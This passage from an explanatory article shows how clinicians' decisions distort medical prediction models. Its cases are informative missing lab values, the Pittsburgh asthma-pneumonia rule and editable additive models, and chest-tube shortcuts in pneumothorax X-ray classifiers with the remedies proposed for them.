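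Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also suggest that hospitals could use a model of clinicians' actions to plan staffing and help catch mistakes. For staffing, it doesn't matter whether the forecast reflects the patient's condition or the doctor's decisions. To see how the model could help catch mistakes, suppose a doctor's actions after a chest scan imply a low risk of a blood clot in the lungs, but a model that reads the scan estimates a high risk. Either the doctor or the scan model has probably missed something, and someone should look again.

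### Using missing values on purpose

Many modellers deliberately use whether a test was ordered as a predictor. Most prediction methods need a value for every input, so modellers must decide what to enter when a patient never had a test. If they fill the gap with an average or an estimate from the patient's other results, they discard the fact that nobody ordered the test. To keep it, they can add a missing indicator, a yes-or-no input that records whether the value is absent. They can also sort results into "low", "normal", "high" and "unknown", or fill in a normal value on the assumption that a doctor would have ordered the test if something had seemed wrong.

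Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, compared such methods on 105,198 admissions to Duke University Hospital. The models predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Results were missing about half the time for five of the 12 laboratory tests and about 90% of the time for the other seven. Methods that allowed missingness to be informative gave better predictions than those that didn't. The "unknown" category and a learned numerical code for missingness worked best for a network that used patients' data over time. Carrying forward a patient's last result, or filling in a normal value if there was none, worked best for models that used a single point in time.

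VitalCare, a commercial early-warning system, also fills in missing values with normal ones. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* reports that using estimates instead made the system's predictions worse. Shahin and colleagues doubt that records can separate a value from the decision to measure it, but they agree that indicators of whether a value is missing are often among the most informative inputs.

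Indicators of which test results are missing can improve a model substantially. In *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis*, they raised the AUROC of one model from 0.754 to 0.841 and of another from 0.740 to 0.836. Indicators of whether the patient had been tested for alpha-fetoprotein and PIVKA-II, two markers of liver cancer, were among the most useful. Doctors commonly check for liver cancer in patients they know have cirrhosis. The model may therefore be recovering a diagnosis that the doctor has already made, which would be of little help to a doctor who hasn't made it.

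Other researchers treat measurement frequency as a problem to correct. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) covers 297,861 Americans, of whom 11% later developed functional impairment. Measurements of albumin, a blood protein, were missing for 32.1% of those who became impaired and 51.4% of those who did not. The study describes measurement frequency as a confounder, because people who are becoming impaired see doctors more often and have more tests.

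### When measuring habits change

The case for using missing indicators depends on doctors continuing to order tests for the same reasons. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) illustrates this with 20,000 simulated patients. Their risk depends on a measurable factor, such as cholesterol, and on a hidden one. Both factors also affect whether the doctor measures the first, which is missing for about half the patients.

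A model with a missing indicator had an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model that had every patient's measurement. The first model did better because the doctor's decision to take the measurement carried information about the hidden factor. When Groenwold applied this model where doctors measured a random half of patients, its AUROC fell to 0.541. When doctors measured everyone, its AUROC was 0.663, but its predicted risks were on average 10 percentage points too high.

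Groenwold calls one cause of such changes "the curse of knowing". Doctors who learn that ordering a cholesterol test affects the score may start ordering it for different patients, so an order no longer indicates the same thing about a patient. He expects this to be less of a problem when a model runs unseen in the record system than when doctors fill in a score chart by hand.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested how well models trained at one hospital predict deaths at others. He trained them on the first 48 hours of data from 7,762 intensive care patients. Some models used the latest values and their trends, and others also used the timing and frequency of measurements. Adding timing and frequency raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876 for later patients at the same hospital, but at 204 other hospitals it went from 0.819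 to 0.818. Trends improved predictions in both settings.

But when Pike trained models on data from many hospitals, measurement patterns improved predictions at hospitals outside the training data, even with only 7,762 training patients. He suggests that variety in measuring habits may matter more than the number of patients, though the datasets also differ in other ways. When he randomly deleted three-quarters of the measurements, models that used measurement timing and frequency did worse than models that didn't. Retraining on the reduced records restored their advantage. Staff don't skip measurements at random, so a real change in monitoring could have a larger or smaller effect.

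The number of measurements can also differ for reasons unrelated to illness. After adjusting for severity and other characteristics, Shi and colleagues found that White patients averaged 11.7 temperature readings in their first day of intensive care and Black patients averaged 9.7. A model that has learned to associate frequent measurement with danger could therefore underestimate the risk for Black patients who are just as ill.

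## Asthma and pneumonia: treatment that makes a dangerous condition look safe

The best-known case of treatment making a dangerous condition look safe comes from a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh. A program there learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, although the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk.

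### Choosing which patients to treat at home

The project aimed to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper than hospital care and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the main dataset, which covers 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died in hospital. The dataset has 46 inputs for each patient, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

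Everyone in this dataset was a hospital patient, so the records contained no information about people who stayed at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore had to assume, as they openly stated, that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that sent patients home at random would have been unethical, so they suggested eventually testing a model by randomising which doctors could see its advice.

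The project's doctors also required a death rate of no more than about 1% among the patients whom a model classified as low-risk. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, met this standard with if-then rules. They weighted each death in the low-risk group 30 times as heavily as a survivor in the high-risk group. The resulting rules classified 1,521 of the test patients as low-risk, and 15 of those died.

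This standard doesn't account for patients who survived because of their treatment. If intensive care saved an asthmatic patient, "low-risk" counts as the correct prediction for that patient, however heavily the researchers penalise failures to predict a death.

Some of the inputs could also reflect the effects of treatment, because the inputs were the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone has only the findings from the first few hours.

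### The asthma rule and the neural network

The asthma rule is known mainly through Rich Caruana, who trained neural networks for the project, because the 1995 and 1997 papers don't print it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule-learning program, trained on one of the project's datasets, learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. According to the paper, asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

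The neural network was the project's most accurate model, but nobody could read what it had learned. The researchers assumed it had found the asthma pattern because the rule learner had. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and its predictions could have counted against admitting them.

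The researchers decided not to try the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression, which gives each input a visible weight. The logistic regression also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but correcting this only required changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues illustrate the loss in predictive performance from this decision with an AUROC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. Those figures match results from a second, smaller dataset, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. The models in that study predicted death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. Logistic regression reached 0.83 with 800 or 1,200 training patients and fell to 0.77 only with the full 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its inputs.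 A rule-based model reached 0.85.

On the larger dataset, the neural network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02, so the researchers probably gave up less accuracy than the usual version of the story suggests.

### How treatment reverses a recorded risk

A patient's recorded risk is an average over the treatments that similar patients received:

P(death | patient) = Σ P(treatment | patient) × P(death | patient, treatment)

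The sum runs over all the available treatments. The first factor is the treatment policy, the written or habitual rule doctors use to decide who gets which treatment. The second is the death rate among similar patients who received that treatment. A model that doesn't have treatment as an input learns only the sum.

In an invented hospital with two levels of care, the numbers might look like this:

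| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate in ordinary care | 20% | 12% |
| Death rate in intensive care | 6% | 8% |
| Share who get intensive care | 95% | 20% |
| Recorded death rate | 6.7% | 11.2% |

The recorded death rate for asthmatics is 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 6.7%, and for other patients it is 0.20 × 8% + 0.80 × 12% = 11.2%. In ordinary care, asthmatics are much more likely to die than other patients, but they look much safer in the hospital's records.

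Suppose the hospital then reserves intensive care for patients whose predicted risk is above 10%. All asthmatics now go to ordinary care, and 200 of every 1,000 die, compared with 67 under the old policy.

The reversal can occur even if asthmatics do no better than others in intensive care. If their death rate there were 10% instead of 6%, asthmatics would die more often than others at both levels of care, yet their overall recorded death rate would still be only 10.5%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

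An ordinary test on held-out patients can't detect the problem, because those patients were treated under the same policy. Correcting the model can even lower its score. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma, and asthma is the model's only input. Ranking asthmatics as lower risk gives an AUROC of 0.52, while ranking them as higher risk gives 0.48, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

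Whether the 6.7% is an error depends on its use. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer forecasting its costs would want the model to include the asthma effect, because its customers will keep receiving the usual treatment. But the forecast is dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that treatment.

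Adding treatment as an input would separate the two levels of care, but the resulting death rates could still be misleading. If the 5% of asthmatics who received ordinary care had the mildest pneumonia, their recorded death rate would be lower than the 20% expected if all asthmatics received ordinary care. Predicting risk under a given treatment therefore requires further assumptions about how doctors chose which patients received it.

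The records may also contain no untreated patients. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease, so its records can't show what would happen to those patients without the aspirin.

In the 2005 study, at one threshold, the neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients. Five of those 394 had a bad outcome. But 132 of them had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues assumed that they would have done equally well at home. Based on that and several other assumptions, they estimated that the model could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States.

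They called the estimate preliminary and cited a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients to support it. In that trial, showing doctors a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. This is encouraging, but doctors who see a model's output can still overrule it when a patient has asthma.

### Whether intensive care explains the lower death rate

The project measured the association between asthma and survival, but doctors explained it from their own judgement. In Caruana's 2017 account, the researchers asked the doctors about the rule at their next meeting. The doctors thought that hospitals probably admitted most asthmatics with pneumonia immediately, and possibly sent them to intensive care. They also thought that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. The 2015 paper presents direct admission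 to intensive care as the usual practice, but it gives no figures for this, and none of the 46 inputs shows which patients went there.

Hospitals' choice of whom to admit could explain the difference, though admission by itself can't, because everyone in the main dataset was in hospital. Suppose that, with or without asthma, half of all pneumonia patients have a mild case with a 2% risk of death and half have a severe case with a 20% risk. If hospitals admit every asthmatic but only the severe cases among other patients, 11% of the admitted asthmatics die, compared with 20% of the other admitted patients. Asthma then looks protective even though it has no effect and nobody gets special treatment. A model that also has vital signs and blood tests can correct for some of this, but only as far as those inputs capture severity.

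Later studies of other patients give some idea of which explanations are plausible. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, by Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, found similar mortality in pneumonia patients with and without asthma. But only 139 of its 4,079 patients had asthma, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The asthmatics were also nine years younger on average, which should have lowered their mortality.

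Studies of influenza more often find that asthmatics do better. Myles and colleagues studied 1,520 patients in UK hospitals during the 2009 pandemic. They found that 11.2% of asthmatics died or needed intensive care, compared with 19.8% of other patients, even though more of the asthmatics needed oxygen on arrival. They attributed the difference to earlier admission and to the inhaled steroids that many asthmatics were already taking. The study counted intensive care as a bad outcome, so sending more asthmatics there would have made their results look worse.

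The evidence on timing is mixed. In *Asthma in older people hospitalized with influenza in Spain*, asthmatics had symptoms for longer before admission than other patients but died less often. The study suggests they responded better to treatment.

There is also direct evidence that hospitals treat asthmatics differently. *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection* reports that 61% of US patients with asthma received oral or intravenous steroids, compared with 29% of patients without it. Overall, the two groups were about equally likely to get antiviral drugs. These figures don't show whether the extra steroids saved lives.

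*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers people with severe sepsis, all of them in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Intensive care is an even less complete explanation for this difference, because both groups received it. However, the percentages are unadjusted, and doctors may have sent asthmatics to intensive care when they were less ill.

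A similar pattern appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a pooled analysis of Spanish studies, found that hospitalised patients with asthma had 27% lower odds of death than those without it.

Outside hospital, asthma looks more dangerous. *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality*, a national cohort study, compared asthmatics who didn't have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with people without asthma. After adjustment, the asthmatics' rate of death from respiratory causes was 53% higher, though their overall mortality was about the same. Respiratory deaths presumably include deaths from asthma itself, so the 53% figure doesn't measure the risk of untreated pneumonia.

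These studies make it believable that asthmatics in the Pittsburgh data really did die less often, but they give less support to intensive care as the main reason. Earlier admission, steroids and a lower threshold for admission could all have contributed. Caruana and colleagues also write that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they aren't in hospital. That is a reasonable medical judgement, but a dataset of hospital patients can't confirm it.

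A hospital can see that the rule is unsafe for deciding whom to admit without settling the question, but it needs an answer to replace the rule with a correct number.

### Reading and editing an additive model

Twenty years after the project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a kind of model that people can inspect piece by piece. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

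log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival, and the model works with their logarithm. In logistic regression every f is a straight line, but in this model it can take any shape. The researchers built the curves from many small decision trees. They trained the model on 100 random resamples of the data, averaged the results, and used the variation between runs to draw error bars.

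They then looked for pairs of inputs whose combined effect the separate curves had missed, and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. For example, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. A reader can view each pair as a coloured map, and the whole model as 56 pictures.

The model was at least as accurate as the less readable alternatives they tried:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
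| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

Each curve gives the score to add for a patient's value. For a patient whose other terms add up to a risk of 10.9%, about the average, an age under 50 adds about −0.27, which lowers the risk to 8.5%. An age of 86 instead adds about +0.35, which raises the risk to 14.7%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1 point. One point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise the same patient's risk from 10.9% to about 25%.

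Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its term has only two values. The score for patients with asthma was below zero, as it had been in the 1990s. Someone editing the model can set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, removing one leaves the model's overall predicted risk roughly unchanged.

The pictures also showed two effects that the original project hadn't noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like the asthmatics, received earlier and more aggressive care. They proposed investigating this before removing or editing the terms.

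That caution seems right, especially for chest pain. The project's 1997 list of inputs describes it as pleuritic chest pain, the sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia can cause. The pain may bring people to hospital sooner, but it may also be recorded less often for patients who were too confused to report it. In the second case, better treatment wouldn't explain the association, which might be a legitimate sign of how ill the patient was.

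Some of the curves reflect how the hospitals recorded data. The model gave a lower risk to patients whose blood urea, a measure of kidney function, was recorded as zero. The researchers took this as a sign that doctors hadn't ordered the test for patients who looked healthy. But the database used zero for both normal and missing results, so the two can't be told apart. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

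### Why deleting the asthma term may not be enough

Deleting the asthma term gives asthmatics the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if they are at high risk without special care. In the invented hospital, a model would learn an asthma score of about −0.56 relative to other patients. Setting it to zero raises an asthmatic's predicted risk from 6.7% to 11.2%, but the risk in ordinary care is 20%. A score of about +0.61 would match the difference between asthmatics and other patients in ordinary care, but it would still predict only 18.8%, because the 11.2% for other patients also reflects some intensive care.

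The +0.61 is hard to get from the hospital's records. It has to come from medical knowledge or from data on asthmatics who received ordinary care for reasons unrelated to their condition.

Other inputs that are correlated with asthma can also make patients look safer. Suppose that 10% of the invented hospital's patients have asthma, and that 60% of asthmatics wheeze, compared with 10% of other patients. Wheezing has no effect of its own on survival. If the researchers delete asthma from the inputs and retrain the model, it predicts a death rate of 9.4% for patients who wheeze and 11.0% for those who don't. A wheezing asthmatic still looks safer than average, and now so does a wheezing patient without asthma.

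Even without asthma as an input, a model trained on the Pittsburgh data could still learn its effect through wheezing, chronic lung disease, or a count of the patient's other diseases, which included asthma. Caruana therefore recommends keeping troublesome inputs during training, so that the model assigns the effect to a term that people can see, and editing that term afterwards.

Editing the asthma term is better than retraining without asthma, but it may not remove the whole effect. When inputs overlap, training can divide an effect between them in different ways, and Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs would change the remaining curves. Someone who edits the asthma term should therefore check the curves for related inputs and any pairwise terms that include asthma. A sensible test is to compare predictions for actual asthmatics before and after the edit, since the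 combined score would decide their care.

The 2015 paper mentions two other repairs the project could have tried on the neural network. One was to retrain it without any asthmatics, which would probably give them roughly the same predicted risk as other patients with similar findings. The other was to record every asthmatic in the training data as having died. That would keep the model from rating them as safe to send home, but its predictions for them would no longer estimate the risk of death.

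### Treatment effects that look normal

The asthma rule attracted attention because it linked asthma to a lower risk of death. In the invented hospital, asthmatics have a lower recorded death rate than other patients only if more than about 63% of them get intensive care. At 60%, their rate is 11.6%, slightly above the 11.2% for everyone else. A doctor reading the model would see that asthma raises the risk a little and might find nothing odd, even though the predicted risk is far below the 20% that asthmatics face in ordinary care.

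A sudden change in a risk curve can be another clue that the curve reflects doctors' decisions. Suppose doctors give a treatment that halves the risk of death to 20% of patients just below some cut-off on a blood test, and to 80% of those just above it. If the risk without treatment is 10% on both sides, the recorded risk drops from 9% to 6% as the test result gets worse. Patients' untreated risk is unlikely to fall at exactly the cut-off in a treatment guideline, so the treatment is a more likely explanation for the drop.

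In the pneumonia model, risk jumped at about ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently. If care became less aggressive at that age, the recorded risk would rise without any sudden change in patients' health. But the error bars were wider at 86, and the jump could be an artefact of the model. The researchers suggest training on another sample to see whether it persists. If it did, chance would be a less likely explanation, but showing whether doctors were the cause would require data on the treatment that patients aged 84 and 87 received.

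## Chest tubes in X-rays: treatment visible in the image

The pneumonia models had no input that showed how doctors treated each patient, but a chest X-ray can show the treatment itself. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It makes breathing less effective, and *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* reports that some forms end in circulatory and respiratory failure without treatment. Doctors may just watch a small pneumothorax, but they often insert a chest tube (also called a chest drain) to let the air out. The tube is visible in the patient's X-rays until doctors remove it.

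X-ray classifiers learn from past images with labels such as "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". Many of the images labeled "pneumothorax" come from patients who already have a chest tube, so a network can get the label right by finding the tube, which is often easier to see than the edge of a partly collapsed lung. The tube is then a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training data but is absent or misleading in the intended use. The patients who most need a detector have no tube, because nobody has noticed their pneumothorax yet. The American College of Radiology therefore advises that an alert system should put suspected cases without a tube ahead of those with one in the radiologist's queue.

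### What an audit of the errors found

The best-known evidence comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). The paper examines a network trained on a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist on the team looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without chest tubes. The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a tube.

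Tubes appeared in 80% of these images. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with tubes and 0.77 for cases without. At a threshold that would falsely flag half of the patients without a pneumothorax, the network detected 99% of the cases with tubes and 85% of the others.

Positive predictive value was 0.90 for cases with tubes and 0.60 for those without, but part of that difference comes from the larger number of cases with tubes. If both figures count the same false alarms, and there are four cases with tubes for every one without, a network equally sensitive to both would still have values of 0.90 and 0.69.

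Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that a dataset contains subgroups that its labels don't separate, and a model may do badly on one of them without anyone noticing. They also point out that tubes may not explain the whole gap. Small, untreated pneumothoraces are subtle, and radiologists often miss them too, so a network that ignored tubes might still do worse on untreated patients.

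### How a high overall score hides a weak one

Suppose a test set has 100 patients with a pneumothorax, of whom 80 have tubes, and a comparison group of patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. Network A relies mostly on tubes. Its AUROC against the comparison group is 0.98 for the treated patients and 0.60 for the untreated ones. Network B uses only the lungs and has an AUROC of 0.85 for both.

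Of the pairs of patients that AUROC compares, 80% include a treated patient, so network A's overall AUROC is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.90

Network A therefore scores 0.90 and network B scores 0.85. But in an emergency department where no patient has a tube yet, network A scores 0.60 and network B still scores 0.85.

Sensitivity can hide the problem in the same way. If network A's alarm catches 78 of the 80 treated patients and 6 of the 20 untreated ones, its sensitivity is 84%, but it misses 14 of the 20 patients the hospital needs it to find.

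The same calculation with the published figures gives about 0.91, not 0.87. Probably either the 80% and the three AUROCs don't all describe exactly the same images, or the subgroups had different comparison patients. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 remains, but the mismatch leaves some doubt about how common tubes were.

### Replications, and patients with a tube but no pneumothorax

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with a network trained on CheXpert, another large public collection. Every comparison used the same 300 patients without a pneumothorax or a tube, and only the positive cases changed. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) also closely reproduced the original result, using labels from a trained tube detector.

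A stronger test includes patients who have a tube but no visible pneumothorax, since a network that relies on tubes should raise false alarms for them. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) included enough such patients to try this, using 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. Of the patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 74.9% had a tube, compared with 12.7% of patients without a pneumothorax.

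| Network | Test images | AUROC, cases with tubes | AUROC, cases without tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | NIH | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Rueckel and colleagues, intermediate version | Munich | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Rueckel and colleagues, final version | Munich | 0.89 | 0.83 |

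When Rueckel and colleagues compared treated cases with tube-free controls, the intermediate network reached an AUROC of 0.86. When they compared untreated cases with controls who had tubes, it could not tell the groups apart. An earlier study, whose abstract appears in *Science and Research*, a publication list from the German Center for Lung Research (DZL), found that networks trained on public data also completely lost the ability to tell the groups apart.

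The size of the pneumothorax alone doesn't seem to explain why networks do better on patients with chest tubes. In the Munich data, about 40% of pneumothoraces were under 1 cm wide, whether or not the patient had a tube. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* also reports that CheXNet, a widely copied network trained on the NIH images, did poorly on patients without tubes in every size group. Treated cases could still be easier to detect for other reasons.

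The harm depends on how a hospital uses the scores. In Munich, X-rays showing a pneumothorax waited an average of an hour and a half for a radiologist's report. A network that moved patients who already had chest tubes to the front of that queue could make untreated patients wait longer.

### Foundation models and a commercial detector

Later networks train on far more data, often by matching X-rays to the text of radiologists' reports. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models on the NIH images. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher, on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, when the pneumothorax cases had tubes. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but this isn't reassuring because it detected pneumothorax no better than chance on another dataset.

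Models may also learn from reports and notes to associate chest tubes with pneumothorax. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), a classifier predicted the pneumothorax label from clinical text alone, and its ten most useful words included "tube" and "pigtail" (a type of thin drain).

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap in MedCLIP, one of the six models. They trained a simple classifier on top of its fixed image network, and the AUROC was 0.840 for patients with tubes and 0.812 for those without. But they appear to have compared patients only within each group. A tube can't help rank patients who all have one, so the small gap is weak evidence about whether MedCLIP uses the shortcut.

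The most encouraging result is for Annalise CXR, a commercial product that detects 124 findings on chest X-rays, which detected pneumothorax about as well in patients without a chest tube as in patients overall. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 2,557 X-ray studies labelled by three specialist radiologists. For simple pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without a tube. For tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which the chest's central structures shift to one side, it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 without a tube.

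These results show that a detector can do very well on patients without tubes. But that group included only 65 simple pneumothoraces, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. The company funded the study and employed most of the researchers, although co-author Oakden-Rayner declared no competing interests. Seah and colleagues didn't report how untreated cases ranked against patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax, the comparison on which the Munich network failed.

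They suggest that the product avoids the shortcut because its training labels cover many findings, including tubes. This is plausible because a network that must report tubes and pneumothoraces separately has to learn to distinguish them. The AUROC dropped most, to 0.968, for patients who weren't upright, and position was the only tested characteristic that the training labels didn't cover. That fits the explanation, but a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. To isolate the effect of the additional labels, someone would have to train the same network without the labels for other findings.

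### Finding weak subgroups

Developers can test a subgroup directly if they already know that it matters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this completing the label scheme, and contrast it with the error audit that led them to the tubes. An audit can reveal subgroups that nobody thought of, but the auditor has to recognise the pattern and may overlook a rare one.

They also tried an automatic search. They sorted the pneumothorax cases in the test set into two to five clusters, using the network's internal numerical summary of each image, and looked for pairs of clusters with very different error rates. In the high-error cluster, 17% of images had tubes, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Someone who looked at images from both clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the tubes.

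The same method did badly on bone X-rays. The network's AUROC was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, compared with 0.91 overall, but the clusters barely separated these cases, which made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other. This kind of search can only find subgroups that are already separate in the network's own summaries. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses the same practical problem, that most methods for improving performance on the worst subgroup require knowing which patients are in it.

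*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to look for misleading features in a network trained on CheXpert images. It then penalises the network during training when its answer depends on such a feature, though the network may still represent the feature internally. In a test with a deliberately misleading feature, accuracy for the worst subgroup reached the highest level possible.

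Tube labels are fairly easy to produce. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two people without medical training studied guidelines and then labelled 3,543 NIH images for tubes. A detector trained on their labels had an AUROC of 0.92 on their own test labels and 0.90 on a radiologist's held-out labels. The resulting public dataset, NEATX, made much of the later work possible.

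But the NIH part of NEATX covers only images with a pneumothorax label, so researchers have used detectors to label the rest. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* reports a detector with 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on held-out NEATX images, which doesn't show how well it works on patients without a pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues' results suggest that automatic labels may be unreliable. Their automatic labels put tubes in 46% of NIH test images without a pneumothorax, far more than the 12.7% in Munich. When they looked closely at five images, they found tubes in three that were labelled as having none.

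### What the remedies changed

To focus the network on the lung, Rueckel and colleagues outlined the pneumothorax on training images and trained the network to locate it as well as detect it. The intermediate network had outlines for 47% of its positive training images, and the final network had them for all. Between the two versions, the AUROC for patients without tubes rose from 0.60 to 0.83, and the gap between patients with and without tubes fell from 0.17 to 0.06. For pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

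Some of this improvement may have come from better training data, because the final network also trained on X-rays from additional hospitals, including a small number from the Munich hospital itself, and excluded positive cases labelled only by automated reading of reports. Using outlines does not require anyone to know about the shortcut beforehand, and it should also discourage a network from relying on other devices or marks outside the outlined area.

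Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, compared several remedies under harsher conditions. They built training sets in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had tubes and 75% of other patients didn't. The easy comparison in their test set was between treated cases and patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. The hard comparison was between untreated cases and patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax. For a standard network on CheXpert images, the AUROCs were:

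| Remedy | Easy comparison | Hard comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Discourage the network from encoding tubes | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Recalibrate by tube status | 0.73 | 0.73 |

An AUROC of 0.23 means an untreated patient with a pneumothorax ranked above a patient with only a tube in fewer than one in four pairs. The remedies' lower scores on the easy comparison aren't a real loss for patients, because much of the network's near-perfect score came from the tubes.

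Recalibration removes the advantage that a tube gives a patient's score. Suppose 75% of training patients with tubes have a pneumothorax and 25% of those without tubes do, so the starting odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. One patient has no tube, but the lung looks suspicious enough to double the odds, which gives a risk of 40%. Another has a tube, but the lung looks healthy enough to halve the odds, which gives 60%. The network therefore ranks the patient with the healthier-looking lung as more likely to have a pneumothorax. If both patients start from even odds, the risk is 67% for the patient without a tube and 33% for the patient with one.

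The method doesn't require retraining, but it needs information on whether each new patient has a tube. It adjusts the scores of all patients without tubes in the same way, which normally leaves their order unchanged. Recalibration therefore doesn't make the network any better at picking out the sick patients in an emergency department where nobody has a tube, and the AUROCs don't show this limit. It only makes the scores of patients without tubes comparable with those of patients who have them, and may put more patients without tubes above the alarm threshold.

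Kina and Petersen also tested two medical foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, without changing their image networks. Recalibration raised the AUROC on the hard comparison from 0.57 to 0.87 for MedSigLIP and from 0.64 to 0.89 for MedImageInsight. On the easy comparison, it lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.76 and from 0.90 to 0.73, respectively. The hard comparison had become the easier one, which suggests that recalibration overcorrected and a tube now lowered a patient's score. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 100 test images and the tube labels came from an imperfect detector, but the results show that a large pretrained model can still depend on tubes.

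Another idea is to generate a copy of an X-ray with the tube removed and see whether the network's score changes. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues planned to explore image generators for adding and removing shortcuts, but they were unsure which medical concepts the generators could handle.

### Hospitals, pen marks and tubes

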